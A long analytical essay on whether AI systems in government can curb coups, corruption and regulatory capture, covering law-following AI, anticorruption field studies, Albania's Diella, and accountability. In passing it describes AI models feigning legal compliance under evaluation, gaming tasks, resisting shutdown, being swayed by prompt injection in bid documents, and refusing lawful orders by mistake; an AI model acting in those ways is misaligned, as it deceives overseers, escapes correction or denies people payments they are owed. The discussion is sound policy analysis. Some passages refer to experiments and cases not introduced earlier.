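In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems could do that work, a small group could seize power without them. The argument also applies to smaller abuses. In 1972, the White House gave the head of the US tax authority a list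 of political opponents to investigate. He locked the list in a safe and took no action, whereas an AI system that obeyed every instruction would have started the investigations.

An unlawful order that needs many officials to cooperate is likely to fail even if each official would probably obey. Suppose each obeys 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a single refusal blocks the order. The chance that all of them obey is about 35% with ten officials (0.9¹⁰) and about 1 in 38,000 with 100. If copies of one model replaced all 100 officials and always made the same decision, with a 90% chance of obeying, the order would go through 90% of the time.

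But officials take cues from one another when deciding whether to obey, and whoever gives the order can replace those who refuse. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order. The refusals still caused a public outcry that helped force Nixon to resign.

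In many other cases, hardly anyone refused. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion of about 500 men. Before their first massacre of Jews in 1942, their commander offered to excuse anyone who did not want to take part, and about a dozen accepted at once. In a very different setting, Australian officials ran the Robodebt scheme for years, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that its income averaging did not fit the law.

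The need for human cooperation is therefore an unreliable check on abuse. It is weakest when the abuse looks like routine administration or its victims are unpopular, and stronger against sudden, visible breaches such as a coup. Removing it without a replacement would still be a serious loss, because even a few refusals cause delay and create witnesses.

### Software that refuses

One proposed replacement is to build refusal into the software. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, because agents that can do expert work on a computer can also use one to break the law. An earlier essay in the same project, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following system as one that rigorously follows a defined set of human laws as if it were a person subject to them, even if its principal wants otherwise. *AI Agents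 Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) adds that, in government, someone should verify that an agent obeys the law before it receives any official power.

If a model reliably refused unlawful orders, this could be a stronger check than needing many people to carry them out. All the copies that would otherwise make an unlawful order easy to carry out would refuse it, and the president could not promote a more willing copy. But he could switch to a different model or have someone retrain this one, so the check also depends on who controls the software.

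Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal side of the proposal but doubts that developers can make compliance last. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law under evaluation and stops when oversight weakens. The o3 experiments give her worry some support, because the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A model could likewise learn to follow the law because it believes the grader wants it to. Officials may also obey the law only because they fear getting caught, but an agency with many officials does not depend on any one official's motives.

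Developers' own codes put more weight on human control than on law. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has treated faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Instructions are usually the clearest sign of that intent, but the model must stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and remain subject to human oversight. In the April 2025 version, those boundaries included a rule against engaging in illegal activity. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Its models must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

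Microsoft's rule about failing a task is aimed at gaming. A model that followed it would have reported a response time of eight and a half minutes and missed the target. Both codes emphasize control, but that doesn't settle what should happen when the person in control gives the unlawful order. A model can refuse an order and still remain under control, up to a point. It can decline to start a list of political audits and still let an official switch it off, which is roughly what a civil servant does by refusing and accepting dismissal. Resisting shutdown because it had concluded that its superiors were acting illegally would be far more dangerous, since the model could be wrong.

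### Who decides what is unlawful?

Some orders are plainly illegal, but most disputes are less clear. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, presumably thought its wage averaging was lawful. An official with doubts can ask the agency's lawyers, and a court can eventually settle the question. With an AI system, the developer makes many of these judgements in advance when it trains the model, and the agency makes others when it writes the instructions. The model then interprets both sets of judgements in each case.

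If the developer decides which orders are unlawful, a private company controls which government orders take effect. If the agency decides, the officials giving the orders can define them as lawful. Leaving the question to the model applies one interpretation of the law in every office at once, before any judge has considered it.

Mistaken refusals are also a problem, because unlawful instructions are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 instructions are unlawful, and that a model objects to nine of them but also to 1% of the lawful ones. It would raise about 1,009 objections, and about 1,000 of them would be wrong. If each objection stopped a payment, the safeguard would harm far more people than it protected.

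A better division would let the model refuse on its own only when an order is plainly unlawful. International criminal law draws a similar line for soldiers, who cannot use a manifestly unlawful order as a defence. In doubtful cases, the model would record its objection and send it to a lawyer or inspector who does not answer to the person giving the order. During the review, the agency would continue payments already due and delay new penalties. The legislature would set the threshold for refusal, and courts would settle disputed interpretations for both the agency and the developer. Under this arrangement, a model with doubts about Michigan's wage averaging could have raised them in 2013 without having to decide whether the practice was lawful.

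## Can the decision-maker be bribed, threatened or tampered with?

An official who would refuse an unlawful order from a minister might still sell a permit to a stranger. In his 1988 book *Controlling Corruption*, the American scholar Robert Klitgaard summed up when this is likely in a formula, which he restated in an article for the IMF (1998):

corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability.

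A clerk has a monopoly if applicants cannot take their case to anyone else. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* objects to the formula, and it does fail as arithmetic, because a clerk who must stamp every complete form has little to offer in return for a bribe, even if he has a monopoly. The formula works better as a list of things to check.

Automation affects monopoly, discretion and accountability, and not always for the better. An online form can end a local clerk's monopoly, but if one program then decides every case in the country, whoever controls it has a larger monopoly than any clerk had. Hand-coded rules move discretion from front-line officials to the designers, as happened with Dutch student grants. A language model that judges whether a bid is "adequate" has discretion of its own, and although it can't be bribed with money, the people who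 can alter it can be. Accountability could improve the most, because software can record every decision it makes, but the record deters corruption only if someone reads it and can trace a suspicious decision to a person.

### Roads in Java, driving tests in Delhi

Thieves do not publish accounts, so researchers have to measure corruption indirectly. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with government money. When the roads were finished, his engineers dug into them to see how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then estimated what each road had really cost and compared this with what the village said it had spent. (He also built several test roads to learn how much material disappears without any theft.)

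Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely examine their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. About 28% of the money was missing in those villages, and the promised audits cut this by about eight percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain, because one of Olken's estimates is 4.8 points.

Villages reported prices honestly but overstated quantities. An auditor can easily check the price of gravel, but not how much of it is under a road. This may also be why almost 20% of the money was missing even where an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly lapses such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. Where the village head faced an election within two years, the estimated loss under an audit was only 6%, so audits seem to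 work better when voters can punish officials for what the audits reveal. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check for.

Olken also tried a cheaper method, inviting villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total loss hardly changed. Theft from wages did fall, probably because workers had much more reason to watch their own pay than to count truckloads of sand.

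*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) followed 822 people in Delhi who wanted a driving licence. The study randomly offered some a bonus for getting it in about a month, close to the legal minimum, and others free driving lessons. A comparison group got neither. Everyone who obtained a licence then faced a surprise road test.

People in the bonus group were about 20 percentage points more likely to get a licence than the comparison group, and got it about 40% faster. But 69% of the bonus group failed the surprise test, meaning they knew so little about the car that the examiner refused to take them on the road. The working paper reports no clear effect of lessons on the chance of getting a licence, while the published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, reports that lessons helped.

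Applicants for a driving licence paid more than twice the official fees on average, yet the researchers found no direct bribes. About three quarters of applicants hired an "agent", a private go-between who dealt with the licensing office. Only 12% of those with an agent took the official driving test, compared with nearly all of the others. Among people who first tried the test without an agent, about 35% failed, whether or not they could drive. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that officials failed people arbitrarily to make them pay an agent.

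The researchers then sent actors to ask agents for quotes. Agents offered a licence to every actor who could not drive, at the normal price. They were much more likely to turn away actors who had no proof of age or address, and almost none could shorten the 30-day waiting period. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials can sell exemptions only from rules that their supervisors cannot check. A supervisor can compare a licence with a birth certificate but cannot tell from the file whether the holder can drive.

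Software would help prevent bribery in the driving test only if it observed the driving. If it issued a licence whenever an examiner typed "pass", the examiner could still sell passes.

### Payments without middlemen

India's rural employment scheme promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Officials have stolen from it by inventing workers, or by claiming wages for real people who neither worked nor got paid. Two large experiments tested whether better payment systems could prevent this.

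In Andhra Pradesh, workers on a government employment scheme began to collect their wages in their own village from bank staff, who checked their identity with a biometric smartcard. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, adopted the cards. Workers' earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same, so the extra money apparently came out of what officials had been taking. The researchers estimate that leakage, the share of spending that never reaches workers, fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, even though only about half of payments had switched to the new system after two years.

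The reform changed both who made the payments and how recipients' identity was checked. In villages that switched, people got their money faster whether or not they had a card, but only cardholders received more of it. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the identity check was what reduced the theft.

Bihar changed an earlier step, the release of money to village councils. Councils had received money in advance, and two higher levels of government had to approve each request for more. Workers' names often reached the public database months later. Under the new system, a council first entered each worker's details, and the state then released the wages automatically, without approval from the levels in between. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2022), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested this in an area with 33 million people. They could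 not be sure it would help, because higher officials who demand a share of stolen money make stealing less profitable for the people below them, and removing those officials might encourage more theft in the villages.

Spending fell by 24%, but a household survey found no fall in the work people actually did. Fake households became slightly rarer in the records. In areas with the reform, the median wealth declared by the scheme's officials was 14% lower than in areas without it.

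Workers waited longer for their wages, however, because someone had to enter the data first, and most councils lacked the equipment or skills to do it. The state also stopped the trial after seven months under pressure from the scheme's officials. Because the household survey was not yet finished, the only figures available showed less spending and later payments, so officials could argue that the reform was destroying the scheme. One of the researchers had helped design the reform as head of the state department. India later introduced a similar system nationwide, and spending on wages fell by 19% in the first year and was still lower several years later.

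Governments have also moved tenders online, so that firms can find contracts and submit bids without visiting an office. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) studies public works in India and Indonesia, where regions made this change at different times. It compares results before and after each change with results in regions that still used paper.

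Paper tenders were easy to rig. In a sample of 188 road contracts from the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, only 33 attracted more than one bidder, and in 24 of those, officials disqualified every bidder but one on technical grounds. The online systems in India, whose effects Lewis-Faupel and colleagues studied, hid the firms' names and prices from officials until the technical check was over.

| Outcome | India | Indonesia |
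|---|---|---|
| Price | No change | No clear change |
| Punctuality | No clear change | Construction projects on time rose from 5% to 20% |
| Quality of construction | Grades rose by about 12% | Not measured |
| Winners from outside the region | More common | More common |

The gains came mostly from better contractors winning, rather than from the same contractors doing better work. The study's estimates for India rule out a fall in prices of more than 2.7%. Bribes may have been too small for less corruption to lower prices much. In a survey of Indonesian firms, the average bribe for a government contract was 1.8% of its value.

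None of these reforms relied on AI. They recorded who claimed money or submitted a bid, and they reduced the number of officials who could interfere. They are good evidence for keeping records that an outsider can check, but they provide little evidence about whether a machine should judge which bid is best.

### Where the opportunity goes

Suppose a city uses an AI system to score bids for resurfacing a road, and no official can change a score. A firm can still bribe or threaten whoever writes the specification. If the specification requires a machine that only that firm owns, the system will follow the rules and choose that firm.

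The firm could also corrupt the data. In Bihar, the software paid wages for whatever names the council entered, and the reform worked mainly because auditors could then look for those people while memories were fresh. In Java, a program reading the villages' accounts could not have detected how thin the gravel was, so someone still had to dig to measure it.

The firm could also target whoever configures the model, since a small change to its instructions or to the weight it gives to price could decide the contract. Finally, the firm could write its bid to sway the model rather than to describe the work. In one version of this, called prompt injection, the model treats text in a document as an instruction. A polished bid can fool an official too, but she will not usually mistake a sentence in it for an order from her boss. A document that sways one copy of a model will probably also sway the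 copies in other offices. This kind of tampering is corruption even if no official takes money, because it makes a public decision serve a private interest.

Replacing an official with a program similarly shifts threats to other people. Criminals can frighten an inspector by following her children to school. They can't frighten a program that way, but they can threaten its administrator or the other bidders.

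### One bribe and one alteration

A bribe normally buys one decision or one official's favour, and the official may later reveal it. Altering an AI system may take more money or skill, but it can change every decision the system makes until someone notices.

This difference matters for deterrence. Suppose that anyone caught loses what they gained and also pays a penalty worth $100,000. A person who cares only about money will cheat unless the chance of getting caught is greater than

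gain / (gain + penalty).

That chance is about 0.1% for an examiner who would take $100 to pass a bad driver, and about 91% for an administrator who would get $1 million to alter the program for thousands of drivers. The real thresholds are lower because most people also fear prison and disgrace, but an agency still has to watch its administrators far more closely than it watched its many clerks. This is feasible because there are so few administrators.

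A good software log shows which account changed which setting and when. This is much stronger evidence than the missing receipts that the Indonesian auditors found. But an administrator who can edit the log can hide a change, so an outside body should hold a copy. The log also cannot show why someone made a change. Giving more weight to local experience, for example, might be a reasonable policy or a favour to a local firm. The agency could therefore require a second person to approve each change and its written justification. It could then rerun a fixed set of old bids to see which results differ.

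Rerunning old bids and checking tenders at random can both miss an alteration that helps only one firm. The old bids may not include any from that firm. If the alteration affects 5 of 10,000 tenders, a random sample of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. A handful of bribes would be just as hard to find by random sampling. Auditors looking for corruption should concentrate on the largest contracts, firms that win unusually often, and tenders where all but one bidder withdrew.

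### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025, Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched Diella, a chatbot that helps people use the government's online services. AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* quotes his promise that Albania would become "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". Rama later told reporters, according to Koha, that it is hard to be fair in "a country of cousins", and a program has no relatives to favour.

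Three months after the appointment, AKSHI's director general and her deputy were under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated contract values, and used threats and violence to make rival firms drop their complaints. They also suspect that the tender criteria were written to favour particular companies, as Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports.

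Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises work by a network of investigative journalists. Headlines such as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), which has the scandal "splashing" Diella, are therefore easy to misread. The IntelliNews article also reports that prosecutors had brought charges by August 2026 but had not yet indicted anyone. An appeals court has overturned some of the asset seizures that prosecutors obtained, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The investigation was continuing in October, when the agency's former director had to report to prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*.

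If the suspicions about the group are correct, most of its methods would have worked even against an incorruptible bid-scoring system. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect the group of having a businessman kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders. A scoring system would have recorded only that the appeals were withdrawn. The case also shows that an agency that builds an anti-corruption tool can itself come under suspicion, which is a good reason to give someone else control of the tool's logs. It is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella.

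The case also cannot show whether an AI system makes tenders less corrupt, because Diella has not yet taken over any part of them. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government release from the Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister said in September 2026 that the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027. In November, Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The agency's own account of the model, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that humans will still make the decisions.

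Under this plan, Diella will oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits, and the evaluation of bids. It will also draw on more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect documents about themselves. Rama said the government was ready to start building the system. The plan is much more modest than his original promise, but it covers the specifications, which a system that only scored bids could not change.

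Charter 97 (2026) cites a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with the government's timetable, under which AI would enter procurement almost two years later.

Albania's procurement had also improved before Diella, according to government figures. Tenders without open competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. In 2025, 23% of contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures are a baseline for judging the new system. The fairest test would be to introduce it in some ministries before others, as Indian states did with online tenders, and compare the finished work as well as the bids. Counting bidders would not be enough, because prosecutors also accuse three businessmen of helping the AKSHI scheme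 through fictitious invoices and sham participation in tenders.

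## Can an interest group or supplier capture the decision-maker?

The allegations in Albania involve threats and rigged tenders, but an industry can also get favourable decisions for years without breaking any law. It can supply the studies that an agency relies on and offer jobs to the officials who read them. Capture means that an organised interest steers a decision-maker in its own favour over a long period, often by legal means like these. Unlike most officials who take bribes, a captured official may sincerely believe that her decisions serve the public.

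### Why a small group can beat a large one

The Chicago economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why industries so often capture their regulators. Suppose a safety rule for spectacles keeps new makers out of the market, and 50 million customers each pay an extra $2 a year as a result. The five existing makers each gain $20 million a year and can afford lobbyists to defend the rule, but a customer who wrote a single letter against it would lose more than $2 worth of time. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers.

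Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An admiring essay in ProMarket calls this conclusion the clearest overclaim in his article. The article became the classic statement of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that it never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

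### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They would require three things of anyone who alleges it:

- an account of the public interest that evidence could contradict
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- intent and action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

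Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the purposes written into statutes could serve as the measure of the public interest.

Much of the best-known evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because in time it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that Olney expected the commission to take that view. They also criticise Stigler for inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits. As the economist Roger Noll observed, every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

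Capture also varies in degree. Suppose a rule would bring the public $100 million in net benefits if nobody interfered. If the industry's influence cuts this to $60 million, the capture is weak in Carpenter and Moss's terms, because the public is still better off with the rule. If the net benefit falls below zero, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish or replace the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer.

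### The revolving door

The US patent office provides some of the best evidence on how the prospect of future jobs affects officials. Inventors usually apply through law firms, which like to recruit former patent examiners and pay them much more than the government does. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not simply pick the strongest applications from firms they liked.

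Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who would otherwise have granted 60 of a firm's 100 applications would have granted about 68 to 71. Grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the future employer's ZIP code, perhaps because examiners wanted to please anyone nearby who might hire them. The patents granted to future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests they were of lower quality.

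Chicago Booth points out that an employer may hire an examiner because it had a good experience with her, but two further results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed in government did not. The study is strong evidence of a shift towards future employers, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement because it does not show that the firms set out to cause the shift. Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge that social norms would produce the same pattern as secret deals.

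Hopes of a better job can also make officials tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the results fitted the idea that lawyers fight hard to show future employers what they can do. There were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, and where the defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers. The contrast with patents may arise because employers can see a trial lawyer's skill when she wins in open court, whereas a law firm mostly notices whether a patent examiner grants its applications.

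### Which channels reach an AI system?

The prospect of a future job can influence the people who choose, configure and check an AI system, though not the system itself. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, the US government's chief information officer used to work for the software contractor Palantir. The group also lists a federal programme that plans to place 1,000 technology specialists in agencies, in partnership with large technology companies. Neither fact is evidence of favouritism, but an agency that worries about where its inspectors will work next should have the same concern about the staff who manage its AI systems.

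A regulated industry can get its information to a model as easily as to an official. The industry often has the best data on costs and accidents, and a model that summarises the evidence will reflect whatever the industry chose to submit. AI also makes submissions quick to write. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes how Southern California's air-pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. In principle, easier commenting should weaken Stigler's argument, because a customer with $2 at stake can now object in seconds, but she still has to know that the rule exists, which an organised group already does.

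Officials can also absorb an industry's outlook without any job offer. Platt (2021) found that none of the SEC enforcement lawyers identified as working there in 2015 had left to represent plaintiffs (investors who sue companies), and only five of those identified in 2019 had done such work before. ProMarket explains that SEC lawyers deal with defence lawyers throughout an investigation but rarely meet plaintiffs' lawyers. Platt suggests that they may therefore pick up the defence side's scepticism about investors' lawsuits, but does not claim to have proven this.

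A model's outlook comes from its training data and later tuning. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, warns that past writing about a policy problem may shape a model's output. If pipeline companies wrote most of the technical literature on corrosion, a model could present their assumptions as neutral facts. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless the companies intended it. Without intent, the harm to the public would be the same, but the remedy would be better evidence rather than a new supplier.

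An industry can also put pressure on an agency by persuading legislators to cut its budget. With AI, similar pressure comes through the contract. A supplier can raise its price once an agency depends on its system, and the government can threaten to take its business elsewhere unless the supplier changes how the model answers. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause with standards for ideological output, aimed at preventing "woke AI". A clause like this could remove a slant from a model's answers or introduce one, depending on who judges neutrality.

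### Changing the model itself

A lobbyist has to persuade officials agency by agency, whereas an AI supplier can alter the model itself, and one change can affect every agency that uses it. Suppose 20 agencies each use the same model for 500 drafting choices a year, and its supplier tunes it to favour the supplier's interests in 2% of them. This would change 200 choices a year, but only about ten in each agency, so no single agency would be likely to notice.

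Government tools already share suppliers. The US Department of Transportation has its own version of Google's Gemini, and the tool that an office led by Elon Musk promoted to other departments also ran mainly on Gemini. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that the British government built its own tool for sorting responses to public consultations, but that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

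Suppliers can also have a direct interest in the rules. Google has the same parent company as Waymo, whose driverless taxis the Department of Transportation regulates. There is no sign that Google has tuned Gemini to help Waymo, and getting caught would put all its government business at risk. But the department would not accept a draft rule on driverless cars from a Waymo employee without telling the public, and the same standard should apply to a draft from Google's model.

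### AI in American rulemaking

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. He typed in a topic and got back a document that looked like a proposed rule but, according to one employee, lacked the legal text. The department's top lawyer told colleagues, "We want good enough," and wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

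Other agencies use AI at other stages. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each public comment as supporting or opposing a proposal (Lee, 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). Ascher adds that the Treasury has reported a tool that can pick out regulations to rescind and draft the documents.

The most ambitious tool is SweetREX, which came from Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). A third-year economics student created it. Goodwin and Salem, of the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, write in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that DOGE used it to review more than 1,000 sections of the housing department's regulations. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify themselves in writing. Goodwin and Salem add that DOGE reportedly used SweetREX to write all of the deregulation at the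 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

In these cases, the known pressure came from political leaders rather than suppliers. The administration wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations, and DOGE built a tool to help. Some industries would gain a lot, but that alone does not prove capture, since an elected president had promised to deregulate. Whether the result serves the public interest depends on the statute behind each rule.

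Nobody has yet shown that an industry or supplier has captured a government AI system. The closest allegation concerns Grok, a model made by Musk's company xAI. Axios (2025) reported that more than 30 groups asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal work because they considered it ideologically biased and insufficiently tested. Skerry goes further, calling the president's order against "woke AI" an attempt to legitimise Grok and spread it through the government. Proving the allegation would require evidence that Grok had changed a decision. The SweetREX tool also counts against it, since Musk's own office built that tool mainly on a rival's model.

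This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can see little of the process. An agency making a rule must ordinarily publish a proposal, take comments and respond to the significant ones, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). It does not have to disclose who wrote the rule. The law professor Bridget Dooling, whose argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), notes that the public has usually not known which staff worked on a rule or whether an outside interest supplied the wording. Agencies also do not acknowledge using AI on particular rules, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed, so people who might sue do not know which rules to challenge.

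A 2022 law requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but the inventories do not show which rules the tools were used on. A student legal group sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to find out how much it had used AI in rulemaking. In July 2026, Public Citizen asked the Office of Management and Budget for its final decisions on Grok (*FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use*, 2026).

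### How slanted are the models?

The size of any slant in regulatory work is unknown. The complaint about Grok is an accusation and doesn't measure it. Researchers often give language models political questionnaires, but these wouldn't measure it either, because a model's responses to left-wing and right-wing statements might not predict how fairly it summarises comments on brake standards.

An agency could measure the slant directly by preparing two versions of the same file, changing only which company would benefit, and comparing the model's recommendations. If the model recommends in the company's favour about half the time, the agency would need about 9,800 files in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a slant of two percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. This is easy with software but impossible with an official, because she would remember the first file when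 she saw the second. However, the test would detect only favouritism towards the companies named in the files, so it would miss an assumption that helps a whole industry, such as a low estimate of how often pipelines leak.

The user may influence a model's output more than the supplier does. Ascher notes that models tend to produce what users seem to want, and that over a long conversation they may start treating a user's premises as established facts. An official who asks for "the case for repealing this rule" will get one from almost any model. This resembles capture only if an organised interest shaped the request, so a fair test of the system has to include the instructions officials actually use.

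### Remedies for officials and models

The usual remedy for the revolving door is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for firms they regulated. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to justify such a ban, because it could put talented people off joining the patent office, and because the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Rotating officials before they grow close to a firm also has limits. The patent office already assigns examiners at random, so firms can't choose them, yet examiners still favoured future employers. Frequent moves also reduce an agency's expertise and leave it more dependent on information from the industry. A simpler measure might be to hide the law firm's name, which the patent office currently prints beside the examiner's on the cover sheet of its letters.

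Using several suppliers helps protect against tampering by one of them, since Google's rivals have no reason to favour Waymo. It helps less against an outlook that the models share, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It would not help much when the decision is about rules for AI itself, because all the suppliers may want similar rules. If the government trained and ran its own model, a supplier could no longer alter it, but whoever runs the government could. If the agency builds on a company's open model instead, it also inherits that company's training choices.

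Publishing a model's prompts takes little effort and would reveal the most common source of slant. Ascher proposes that officials who review a model's draft should also see the prompts behind it. Agencies could go further and publish the prompts with the proposed rule, so that commenters could object to leading questions in them as well as to the rule itself. Companies might then tailor their comments to the prompts, but lobbyists already tailor their arguments to the officials they meet.

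Outside auditors need access that many contracts do not provide. Goodwin and Salem explain that agencies usually buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial goods, which do not oblige a supplier to give the government more rights than other customers get. An agency therefore generally can't compel the supplier to disclose its training data or audit logs. Goodwin and Salem recommend negotiated contracts, which are slower but can require such disclosure. A negotiated contract could also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so that auditors could repeat the paired-file test on each new version before the agency used it. The auditors would also need protection from capture, because if they hoped for later work from the supplier, they would be in much the same position as the patent examiners.

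## Who answers for a wrong decision?

An auditor can establish that a decision was wrong, but someone still has to explain it, correct it and face the consequences. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the explanation and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

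On this definition, publishing data does not make an agency accountable, because nobody in particular can question the agency about it. Consulting the public before a decision doesn't either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. The actor must also face possible consequences, or it is only supplying information. These consequences can be informal. Bovens mentions Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose public image and career were ruined by the publicity. An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but can give parliament the findings it needs to press a minister.

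| Step | Official | Agency | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum asks | Can summon her, unless she has left | Can demand files and witnesses | Can query it, if the agency kept that version |
| The decider explains | From memory and notes | In submissions that lawyers have checked | At any length, but perhaps inaccurately |
| The forum judges | What she knew and did | Its procedures and choices | Its error rates and outputs |
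| Consequences follow | Reprimand, demotion, dismissal | Compensation, lost powers, resignations | Retraining or withdrawal, neither of which is a penalty |

Since no penalty affects an AI system, whoever is holding someone to account for a wrong decision has to find a person or organisation behind the system. When an agency has bought a language model, the caseworker can blame the manager who told her to use it, the manager can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the instructions that the agency wrote.

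### What penalties are for

A penalty can compensate the victim, correct the fault, express blame and deter others. Compensation only requires money, so an agency can pay it whether an official or an AI system made the decision. Software is often easier to correct, because an agency can fix it once for every later case, but Caputo (2026) points out in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that overturning one biased examiner's decision may not change even her own later decisions.

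Blame makes sense only if whoever is blamed could have understood that the act was wrong and acted differently. Someone who lost her savings to a debt she didn't owe may want an apology as well as a refund, and the apology has to come from a person who had a choice.

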